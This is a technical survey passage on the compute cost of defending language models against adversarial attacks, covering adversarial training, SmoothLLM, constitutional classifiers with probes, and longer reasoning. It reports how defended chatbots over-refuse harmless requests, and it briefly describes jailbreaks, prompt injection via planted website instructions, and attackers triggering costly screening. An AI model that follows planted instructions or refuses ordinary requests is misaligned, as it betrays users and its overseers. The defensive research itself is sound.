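For chatbots, the clearest comparison of training compute is between R2D2 and continuous adversarial training (CAT). R2D2 searches for harmful prompts made of real tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) proposed CAT as a replacement. CAT shifts the vectors of a forbidden request in ten gradient steps, much as FreeLB does for BERT, then trains the model to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, though a variant called CAPO leaves these out.

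R2D2 uses 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes to find one adversarial prompt, while CAT uses 10 of each. Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2's whole training run takes 299 times as many passes, but that figure compares it with CAPO. Their totals for R2D2 and CAT, 165.6 million and 234,000 passes, differ by a factor of 708. Both ratios count a backward pass as equal to a forward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation, R2D2 takes 201 times as much computation as CAPO and 474 times as much as CAT.

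By the same counts, R2D2 takes about 96 times as much computation as the same training without attacks. The multiple is about 2.1 for CAT and 6 for CAPO. The γQ/3 rule gives a similar figure for R2D2, 107, since the program attacks 32 of the 256 texts in each batch. Search takes up 99% of R2D2's computation, and the gradient steps take up 53% of CAT's.

One update took 1,568 seconds for R2D2 and 3.2 seconds for CAT on the same kind of chip, although R2D2's batches were four times as large. At those speeds, CAT's 780 updates would take 42 minutes and R2D2's 2,000 would take 36 days. *MixAT* (2025) puts R2D2 at more than 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, so the R2D2 projection may be too high.

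MixAT, a successor to CAT, applies the vector shifts to rephrased versions of forbidden requests. Rephrasing takes little computation and moves the starting point closer to what real attackers write. The table gives results for the model Zephyr-7B. The third column is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one of several attacks worked, a stricter measure than the average. The last column is the share of requests answered in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

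| Training | Cost multiple | At least one attack worked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 96 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 2.1 | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| MixAT | similar to CAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with token search | 8 times MixAT | 7.5% | 56.4% |

On BERT, searching for real words gave the best protection, and the usual embedding-space methods often gained only a few points. On Zephyr, shifting embedding vectors worked about as well as searching for tokens and took a small fraction of the computation, possibly because Zephyr has to learn only one response, a refusal, instead of the correct label for every text. This would also explain why Zephyr refuses so many harmless requests.

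Adding token search to MixAT halved the attack success rate, from 15.0% to 7.5%. But it took eight times the computation, and the model refused 44% of harmless requests, up from 26%. Even with plain MixAT, Llama3-8B refused 60% of the XSTest requests, compared with 2% for the undefended model.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that Zephyr trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", probably because the forbidden requests in its training data were mostly commands. It answered only 17 of 40 harmless commands. Standard tests did not reveal the problem. The model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3%. But this test leaves out the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. With the formatting, the model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions.

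The robustness figures are less certain than the costs. Against PAIR, an attack that uses another language model to rewrite requests, Xhonneux and colleagues report success rates of 60% for R2D2 and 10% for CAT. *MixAT* reports 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT, which reverses the order. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 requests, so their figures are noisy, but noise can't explain a reversal this large. The attack settings probably differed.

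CAPO's robustness gains depend on the attacks used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the model Gemma with CAPO's loss but without attacks, the success rate of GCG, a token-search attack, barely changed. Training with attacks of a single gradient step lowered that rate by 62.5 percentage points, about as much as training with ten steps. Using one step would reduce CAPO's multiple from 6 to 1.5 by pass counts, although Gemma lost slightly more accuracy on ordinary tests.

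Once an attack uses vectors, speeding it up further saves much less. In *latent* adversarial training, the attack shifts vectors in the model's inner layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an eight-step attack takes about two thirds of the computation, so even eliminating that computation would make training at most about three times as fast. He, Lin and colleagues run the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model and train only 0.0118% as many parameters as the full model has. This cuts the operations per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness.

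### Several answers to every prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies randomised smoothing to chatbots. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each and has the model answer all of them. A checking function then classifies each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the harmless ones. The defence works because many attacks depend on an exact string of characters. Replacing 10% of the characters in such a string lowered the success rate of one leading attack to below 1%.

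Let α be the probability that the random changes disable the attack in a single copy. The probability that the vote blocks the attack is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If α is 90%, one copy blocks the attack 90% of the time, two copies 99%, three copies 97.2% and four copies 99.6%. Two copies do better than three because a tie counts as a blocked attack. This helps explain why Robey and colleagues reported up to 20 times more robustness from a single extra query.

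The model has to write a full answer for each of the N copies, which takes N times as much computation as a single answer, and checking the answers adds more time. Two copies are far fewer than the 16 that SAFER used with BERT, but each extra answer takes a 7-billion-parameter model about as much computation as 100 BERT classifications. Even if the model writes the answers in parallel, the user can't see any of them until the vote is over, whereas chatbots normally display an answer as they write it.

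Robey and colleagues describe the loss of performance on four standard benchmarks as modest but not negligible. The model answers a garbled version of the user's prompt, which matters more for a detailed question than for assigning one of two labels to a film review. The benchmark scores also don't measure how many harmless requests the model refuses. The defence's guarantee covers only attacks that fail once a certain number of characters change, and a persuasive request in ordinary sentences may still work despite many typing errors.

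### Screening requests and answers

A developer can leave the model unchanged and use other models to check its inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe such a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, used language models to generate examples of both, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier scores the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through and users don't have to wait for the full text.

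An early version of Anthropic's classifier defence refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for normal use. The improved version used classifiers built from a smaller Claude model. In automated tests using chemical weapons requests, it lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was larger on chemistry questions, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on chemists.

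Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the overhead in three stages:

- They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its request, because some answers look harmless on their own. This version was more robust but took 50% more computation.
- They put a smaller classifier in front of it and sent on only the exchanges that the smaller one flagged, about 10% of the traffic.
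- They replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the vectors that Claude produces anyway while writing its answer. The probe sends on 5.5% of the traffic.

The probe requires very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

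The table gives computation relative to the older system. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden test questions.

| System | Relative computation | Serious weaknesses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
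| Small classifier first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The formula for selective defences of BERT also works here. The small classifier takes about a third as much computation as the large one, so checking everything with the small one and 10% with the large one takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large one's computation. Using a probe that takes almost no computation and sending on 5.5% of traffic lowers this to 0.055, a further reduction by a factor of 7.9, and Cunningham and colleagues measured about 8. The earlier drop from 150% to 27.8% came mainly from a faster large classifier, which alone cut computation by a factor of three.

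If the older system added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, 3.5% of that would be 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. TextShield's detector made BERT queries take 3.4 times as long. BERT is small, so a detector adds a lot to it, while the screen for a large model can be much smaller than the model itself and can reuse its vectors. A test-time defence can now add about 1% to the compute instead of multiplying it, which is the clearest reversal from small classifiers to large models.

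The evidence on robustness and refusals is weaker than the evidence on cost. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four serious weaknesses, so finding only one could be luck. The final version refuses 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million, which is about a third less than the 0.073% the table gives for the older system. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points. The two versions in between refused less than the final one.

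Testing relies on people as well as computers. In the 2025 programme, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the early version, and Anthropic paid them $95,000. Testers spent another 1,700 hours attacking the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. Experts outside the main programme found such methods against the version with the small classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

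Other developers have adopted similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's models, cites several studies in which probes worked as a first check before a language model that needs more compute. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide what its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner separately from the answer. This keeps waiting times short, but a user may read a harmful answer before the check is finished. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, which it says takes significant compute.

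Attackers can still trigger the large classifier on purpose. If all of one user's exchanges went to it instead of 5.5% of them, the compute for screening that user would rise 18-fold, from about 1% of the compute used to write the answers to about 18%. The increase in total compute would still be much smaller than the 25-fold slowdown for a review that triggers SAFER, because writing the answers would still take more compute than screening them.

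### Longer reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can let them write more of it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested the effect of longer reasoning on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI. They did no adversarial training and told the models nothing about the attacks.

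Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a website that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, attacks on these tasks usually succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

The extra compute depends on how long the model reasons. If it writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer to a 50-token request, it processes almost ten times as many tokens as it would without reasoning. But longer reasoning also improves answers to ordinary questions, whereas most defences leave them unchanged or make them worse. A developer who already uses long reasoning therefore needs no additional compute for any robustness it adds.

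Longer reasoning did not reliably help with requests for harmful information, the case that matters most for jailbreaks. The attacker could often find a wording for which an answer didn't clearly break the rules, and human judges often disagreed about such answers. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule but doesn't make a vague rule clearer. On some other tasks, attacks initially succeeded more often as reasoning increased, possibly because the model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to make the model reason less. Their experiments measure how often attacks succeed, so they don't show whether longer reasoning leads to more or fewer wrongful refusals.

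### Break-even volumes for large models

In the break-even formula, both the training cost and the query cost grow with the model's size, so size largely cancels out. CAT's whole training run takes about as much computation as 351,000 forward passes over a text, and R2D2's takes 167 million. If answering a query takes about as much as one such pass, these are the rough break-even volumes:

| Test-time defence | Extra cost per query | Break-even with CAT | Break-even with R2D2 |
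|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, two copies | 100% | 350,000 queries | 170 million |
| Classifiers of 2025 | 23.7% | 1.5 million | 700 million |
| Probe and classifier, 2026 | 1% | 35 million | 17 billion |

At a million queries a day, CAT becomes cheaper than two-copy SmoothLLM within hours and cheaper than the newest classifiers after five weeks. R2D2 would take 46 years to become cheaper than the newest classifiers. Longer answers would lower all the break-even volumes, as would accounting for the fact that generating tokens one by one uses a chip less efficiently than training does. Including the cost of training the classifiers and generating their examples would further lower the volumes in the last two rows, but neither classifier paper reports that cost.

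Developers use safety training and screening together. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their testing programme, 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, 14% after ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers added. That safety training was not adversarial training of CAT's kind. None of these studies compares CAT or MixAT, a screening system and longer reasoning on the same model, with the same attacks and the same harmless requests. We therefore don't know how much robustness adversarial training would add to a model that already has a screen with 1% overhead, or whether the gain would justify the additional refusals.

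## How can these costs be measured and reported fairly?

Published timings of the same defence can differ by a factor of three. In January 2025, Wang and Lin reported that PGD, an embedding-space method, made training on the paraphrase dataset MRPC take 10.2 times as long. In July, Wang and colleagues reported a figure of 3.3 in their paper on PURE. Yang Wang and Chenghua Lin co-wrote both papers, and both timings used five attack steps on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

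| Method, trained on MRPC | Wang and Lin, RoBERTa | Wang and colleagues, BERT | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ×10.2 | ×3.3 | 3.1 |
| TAVAT | ×3.9 | ×1.6 | 2.4 |
| Flooding-X | ×1.3 | ×1.0 | 1.3 |
| FreeLB | ×3.1 | ×2.6 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | ×1.2 | ×1.1 | 1.1 |

The change of model explains little of the difference in cost. RoBERTa has 124 million parameters to BERT's 109 million, but nearly all the extra ones are in its larger table of word vectors, and a forward pass looks up only a few rows of that table. Also, a cost multiple compares the cost of a model with a defence to the cost of the same model without it.

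A slower undefended run would lower every multiple by the same factor. This could explain the ratios of 1.1 to 1.3 in the last three rows. After allowing for the slower run, PGD still differs by a factor of about 2.6 and TAVAT by about 2.

The two figures for TAVAT probably differ because the settings did. Wang and Lin ran it with five steps. Wang and colleagues say they set PGD, FreeLB and InfoBERT to five steps and left other settings at their defaults, so TAVAT apparently ran with its default number of steps. If five steps give ×3.9, one or two would give about ×1.6 or ×1.7.

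The PURE paper seems to pair the robustness of a five-step TAVAT with the training time of a shorter run, which makes that robustness appear to take less training time than it did. On MRPC, the PURE paper and Wang and Lin's paper report identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for undefended BERT, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT under two attacks. The figures almost certainly come from the same trained models, and Wang and Lin trained TAVAT with five steps.

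The difference between the two papers' multiples for PGD, ×3.3 and ×10.2, can't be traced because neither timing section gives seconds, the batch size or the number of repeats. One possible factor is the time a program takes to load the model and data. MRPC has only 3,668 training pairs, so four ordinary epochs may take about a minute and a half. If PGD takes five times as long and both timings include a minute of loading, the measured multiple is 510 seconds divided by 150, or 3.4. Loading time would therefore account for ×3.3 but not for ×10.2, which is well above the maximum of six calculated by counting passes.

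### Is A2T faster than TextFooler?

Yoo and Qi found A2T 2.9 times as fast as TextFooler on long IMDB reviews. Formento and colleagues found A2T slower on the short reviews of MR, where generating training examples took 2,655 units of GPU time with A2T and 494 with TextFooler.

The two studies divide attack time by different counts. Yoo and Qi timed attacks on 1,000 texts, whether or not they succeeded. Formento and colleagues timed how long it took to produce a set of successful examples, about 850 for TextFooler and 1,700 for A2T. A2T changes few words and often fails, so it has to attack many more texts to fill its set. In Yoo and Qi's tests, it fooled BERT on 20.9% of MR reviews. At that rate, A2T would have to attack about 8,100 reviews to get 1,700 examples, while TextFooler needs about 1,000 to get 850.

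The SemRoDe paper also doesn't report how often A2T repeated its search during the seven epochs of training. The table shows how much these choices matter. Its second row is an estimate based on the success rates.

| GPU time per | TextFooler | A2T, one search | A2T, seven searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful example | 0.58 | 1.56 | 0.22 |
| Review attacked | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

A2T is faster per review attacked whether it searched once or at least three times, but per successful example it is slower in the first case and faster in the second. Counting successes also shrinks the advantage that Yoo and Qi measured. On IMDB, TextFooler took about 20 seconds per success and A2T about 14, which makes A2T 1.5 times as fast rather than 2.9 times.

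Text length also affects how much computation a method saves. A2T's gradient ranking saves nearly 200 forward passes on a 200-word review but only 17 on a 20-word one.

In the same table, Formento and colleagues report the time taken to generate TextFooler examples for three different training methods. The job was apparently the same each time, but it took 473, 494 and 537 units. A 10% difference between single timings, such as ×1.0 and ×1.1, may therefore be noise.

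### What belongs in the multiple

Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, give formal definitions that also work for text defences. Their own subject is privacy, specifically attacks that reveal whether a record was in a model's training data. They define the time per query as the average over N inputs of the model's own time plus the defence's:

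$$T_{\text{query}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t^{(i)}_{\text{model}}+t^{(i)}_{\text{defence}}\right)$$

Inference overhead is this time for the defended model divided by the same time for the undefended one. Training overhead is the ratio of the total training costs:

$$\text{Training overhead}=\frac{T_{\text{train}}^{\text{defended}}}{T_{\text{train}}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

The numerator includes every model that the deployed system needs, such as a separate detector, but not models trained only for comparison. MemGuard, for example, is a defence that alters only the classifier's output scores, but its training overhead was still 1.66 because it has to train a second network. Its inference overhead was 199 because it solves an optimisation problem for every input.

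"Overhead" here means a ratio, so an overhead of 2 means twice the time. Other researchers would call that an overhead of 100%, and a reader who confuses the two conventions will misjudge the time by one run of the model.

The definition covers all *training*, which leaves some doubt about synonym tables and generated attacks. A safer version adds preprocessing, P, to the training cost, T, before dividing by the undefended training cost, T₀:

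$$M=\frac{P+T}{T_0}$$

Wang and colleagues left preprocessing out of their training times for SAFER and DNE, and how much this matters depends on the size of the dataset. If preparing the synonym lists took three minutes and ordinary training on MRPC took 90 seconds, SAFER's training multiple would rise from 1.1 to 3.1. On Yahoo! Answers, where ordinary BERT training took Yang and colleagues about 31 hours, the same three minutes would add about 0.2% to that time.

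Reported training times may also leave out part of the training. Formento and colleagues report 883 units of training time for DSRM, which perturbs the training data once per update, compared with 365 for ordinary training. That is 2.4 times as long, measured over seven epochs. But they state in their appendix that they trained DSRM on MR for 50 epochs and kept the best model. At the same speed, 50 epochs would take about 6,300 units, or 17 times as long as ordinary training. The accuracy they report for DSRM presumably comes from the 50-epoch run.

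A method's cost can vary greatly with its settings. The cost multiple for InfoBERT, an embedding-space method with extra terms in its loss, was 3.8 in the PURE paper and 14.8 in the SemRoDe paper, mostly because the first used 5 gradient steps and the second used 15.

### Tuning runs and failed runs

A published multiple usually describes one successful run. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, give a rule that includes the others:

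$$\text{Cost of a result} \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training set, and H is the number of training runs used to choose the settings. Most timings of text defences compare E and leave out H.

Wang and Lin's experiments show how much H can add. They tried three learning rates for each method and five strengths of label smoothing. If they ran every combination, label smoothing took 15 runs and the undefended model three. On MRPC one run with label smoothing takes 1.1 times as long as an ordinary run, so the multiple including tuning is

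$$\frac{15 \times 1.1}{3}=5.5$$

By this measure, label smoothing takes more time than PGD in the PURE paper. PGD ran with a library's default settings, which keep its running time low but may also limit its accuracy under attack. Larger perturbations doubled that accuracy in tests by Li and colleagues.

Some methods don't work until someone has tuned them. In Formento and colleagues' tests, InfoBERT did not become robust with its original step size for the perturbation, so they increased the step size to the highest recommended value and raised the number of steps from 3 to 15 for BERT on MR, and to 25 for RoBERTa. They also found that one version of their own method, based on a distance measure called optimal transport, was unstable and worked only within a narrow range of settings. It makes sense to report the cost of developing a defence separately from the cost of using it, because a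 developer who adopts the final version doesn't have to repeat the failures, although new data will require repeating some of the tuning.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the best result a researcher can expect from a given number of trials. Suppose one defence reaches 50% accuracy under attack with a fifth of its possible settings and 30% with the rest. The expected best result after n random trials is

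$$30 + 20\,(1-0.8^{n})$$

This gives 34% after one trial and 43% after five. A second defence that reaches 40% with any setting is better for a developer who can run up to three trials and worse for one who can run four, a difference that a single best score doesn't show.

Conferences now ask for some of this information. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, asks authors to state the hardware, memory and time used for each experiment, and whether the whole project took more compute than the reported runs. The Association for Computational Linguistics asks authors for their total computing budget, how they searched for hyperparameter settings, and whether each result is an average or comes from a single run. Neither checklist was written for defences, so an author can answer every question without reporting the time per query or the compute used to generate attacks.

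### Testing can cost more than training

Compute figures given as multiples of ordinary training leave out robustness tests, which also take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS to attack every correctly classified pair in MRPC's test set of 1,725. Against undefended BERT, the three attacks together needed an average of 447 model calls per pair, or about 650,000 forward passes in total. Four epochs of training take the equivalent of 44,000 forward passes. Testing the undefended model took about 15 times as much compute as training it, and testing PURE took about 20 times as much, because attacks search for longer against a more robust model. These totals don't include the sentence encoder that TextFooler also runs.

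Most researchers attack a sample instead, usually 200 to 1,000 texts. The margin of error for a measured accuracy p on n texts is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 20%, the 95% margin of error is 5.5 percentage points for 200 texts, 3.5 for 500 and 2.5 for 1,000. Many gains in published tables are smaller than that. Running all defences on the same texts makes the comparison somewhat more precise, since some texts are easy or hard for every model.

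Larger test samples don't remove the variation between training runs. Wang and Lin tested BERT with PGD on all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, and so did the PURE team. PGD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 8.7% in the earlier paper and from 6.3% to 12.6% in the later one. The second gain was three times the first, with the same method, model and test set. Different settings may be partly responsible, but a reader of either paper alone would have no reason to doubt its figure. A fair test needs several trained copies of each model, each attacked separately. Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once with fixed random seeds, which makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't show how much it would vary.

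### Why different units give different rankings

Formento and colleagues gave FreeLB++ 30 gradient steps per update and InfoBERT 15. InfoBERT took 16% longer to train than FreeLB++ despite using half as many steps, possibly because of its extra loss terms. FreeLB++ took 12.7 times as long as ordinary training, less than half of what would be expected from its step count.

PURE shows a larger gap between operations and time. For a text of 128 tokens, exactly calculating the direction that PURE removes takes roughly 200 million operations, less than 1% of the 28 billion that BERT needs to read the text. Yet the exact version made queries take 1.5 times as long, probably because graphics processors are fast at multiplying large matrices but slow at long series of small steps that depend on each other. The randomised version reduced this to 1.1 times. Counting model calls would show no difference,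 since every version makes one call per query.

Schwartz and colleagues prefer operation counts because they don't depend on the hardware. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, warn that parameters, operations and speed can each favour a different model, and that authors can mislead by reporting only one. Authors can address both concerns by reporting operations and seconds. When the two measures conflict, as they do for PGD and PURE, that is a reason to look at the code.

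### When attacking fewer texts saves no time

Attacking only a fifth of the training texts may save no time on a graphics processor that is mostly idle, even though it should cut the computation for the attacks by four fifths. In *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, Zhan, Wang and Xiong measured how long a ten-step gradient attack takes as the number of images grows. At first the time hardly changes, because starting each operation, allocating memory and synchronising the chips take a fixed time. Beyond a certain number of images, the time rises in proportion to the number.

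They call this point the overhead throughput and measure it in batches of 128 images:

| Image model | Four RTX 6000 Ada | One RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | 6 batches | 1 batch |
| WideResNet-34-10, 46 million parameters | 3 batches | 0.125 batches |

With the small model on four processors, attacking six batches takes about as long as attacking one, so attacking only the most useful 30% of each batch reduces the number of operations but not the running time. With the large model on one processor, the running time stays fixed only up to 16 images, so attacking fewer than 128 saves time.

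Zhan and colleagues use the idle capacity by attacking several batches at once and then updating the model on them one at a time. If an attack takes σ times as long as an update and the program combines b batches, training speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{b(\sigma+1)}{\sigma+b}$$

For a ten-step attack on 30% of each batch, σ is about 10 and four batches fit into one attack, which gives a factor of 3.1. In one test on small colour images, the measured factor was 3.45. The drawback is that some attacks are slightly out of date, because the model changes between the first update and the last.

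Their examples are images and tables of numbers, not text, and they exclude large pretrained language models from their intended uses. But the same effect is likely for BERT on short texts. ResNet-18 needs roughly 140 billion operations to process a batch of 128 small images, and BERT needs as many for about 650 tokens. That is 32 short film reviews from MR, if the program doesn't pad them to a greater length, but only three reviews from IMDB. So a single RTX 4090 could be partly idle when training BERT on MR and fully busy when training it on IMDB.

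Word searches, which choose substitutes one word at a time, are even more likely to leave a processor idle. Trying 20 substitutes for one word in a 20-word review requires the model to process only 400 tokens. A program that attacks several short reviews at once could finish much sooner with the same number of model calls. Two researchers can therefore correctly report very different times for the same attack.

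### Prices

Most developers care about the cost in money, which combines time with the price of the hardware. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, compared several types of graphics processor for training and attacking image classifiers. Newer hardware shortened training, but the money and power it required rose far more than accuracy did. If a processor halves the training time but its hourly price is four times as high, training costs twice as much.

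Prices also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $130 would cost about $10 a year later. The estimate reflects better models as well as cheaper computing, so it doesn't give the future price of training the same BERT model. But it means an undated dollar figure is nearly useless. A figure in hours on a named processor stays useful for longer, because readers can multiply it by the current hourly price.

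### Comparing defences at equal robustness

A low cost is of little use if the defence hardly works, so the fairest comparison is between the costs of reaching the same accuracy under attack. Since most papers test only one setting per defence, the practical alternative is to plot accuracy under attack against the cost multiple, preferably with cost on a logarithmic scale. A defence is worth considering if no other has both a lower cost and higher accuracy under attack.

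The figures of Formento and colleagues for BERT on MR can serve as an example. The multiples include the generation of attacks.

| Training | Cost multiple | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 86.0% | 13.8% | 21.2% |
| DSRM, timed for 7 epochs | 2.4 | 87.6% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| SemRoDe | 3.4 | 85.8% | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| FreeLB++ | 12.7 | 84.2% | 16.4% | 26.6% |
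| InfoBERT | 14.8 | 82.6% | 19.6% | 31.4% |

DSRM appears to need the least compute to reach 20% accuracy under TextFooler. But if it was trained for 50 epochs, its true multiple is 17. SemRoDe then needs less compute and is nearly twice as accurate under attack, so these results give no reason to choose DSRM. Omitting the number of epochs can therefore change which defences belong on the plot. FreeLB++ doesn't reach 20% with these settings, and InfoBERT's 19.6% is too close to tell whether it does, given a test of 500 reviews.

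Tuning changes a defence's accuracy under attack without changing the cost of a run. SemRoDe's accuracy under the TextFooler attack ranged from 31.8% to 39.6% as Formento and colleagues varied its penalty weight between 0.1 and 10.

The strength of the attack matters even more. Formento and colleagues let TextFooler choose from different numbers of substitutes per word:

| Substitutes per word | Ordinary BERT | SemRoDe | Gain, in points |
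|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% | 18.0 |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% | 25.6 |
| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 20.6 |

Accuracies from two papers are comparable only if the attacks had the same candidate words, the same limits on changing the meaning and the same number of calls to the model. Wang and Lin and the PURE team both used the default settings of TextAttack, a public library, which makes their results easier to compare. But they note that the library has few attacks developed after 2021.

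A plot based on standard attacks can also mislead. High-temperature training would look almost unbeatable on it, but most of the gain can disappear under Raina and colleagues' calibrated attack. Each defence should therefore have two points on the plot, one for a standard attack and one for the strongest adaptive attack tried so far. The adaptive attack needs its own budget, since an attacker who averages out random noise may need ten times as many calls.

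A single score is a poor substitute for a plot. Forough and Haddadi propose a score that subtracts the loss of clean accuracy from the average fall in attack success. It gives equal weight to a point of accuracy and a point of attack success, and it leaves out computational overhead, so MemGuard's score doesn't fall even though the defence makes queries 199 times slower. Forough and Haddadi advise drawing conclusions mainly from the results for each attack.

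### A reporting table, filled in

The table below lists the costs and results a developer needs to compare defences. The right-hand column gives what Formento and colleagues report for SemRoDe, with TextFooler as its training attack. SemRoDe is one of the better-documented defences, but the reported information still has many gaps.

| Item | SemRoDe, BERT on MR |
|---|---|
| Data and training length | 8,500 reviews, 7 epochs |
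| Hardware | Server with eight Tesla V100 processors; number used for the timing **not stated** |
| Ordinary training | 365, unit of time **not stated** |
| Preprocessing | 537, to generate about 850 altered reviews |
| Defended training | 694 |
| Training multiple, with preprocessing | 3.4 |
| Other models needed | A sentence encoder, during preprocessing; memory **not stated** |
| Model calls during preprocessing | **Not stated** |
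| Time per query | **Not measured**; should be ×1.0, as nothing runs after training |
| Clean accuracy | 85.8%, compared with 86.0% undefended |
| Accuracy under TextFooler | 39.0%, compared with 13.8% |
| Accuracy under inserted characters | 58.8%, compared with 48.0% |
| Accuracy under inserted punctuation | 51.0%, compared with 36.0% |
| Test sample and repeats | 500 reviews, one run; margin of about 4 points at 39% |
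| Tuning | At least five penalty weights and three distance measures; cost **not stated** |
| Cost of the robustness tests | **Not stated** |
| Energy or price | **Not stated** |

The missing unit of time doesn't affect the multiple, but without it readers can't work out how many queries SemRoDe would have to handle before it uses less total compute than a test-time defence. They also need the number of processors for this calculation.

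Formento and colleagues' table of settings lists the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers as frozen for SemRoDe, meaning that training doesn't change them. A program that freezes those layers can skip most of the backward pass, so training should take about 0.8 times as long as ordinary training, even with a second batch of altered reviews at each step. But the measured run took 1.9 times as long. Either the timed run didn't freeze the layers, or the program computed gradients that it never used. In the second case, SemRoDe could be trained in less than half the published time.
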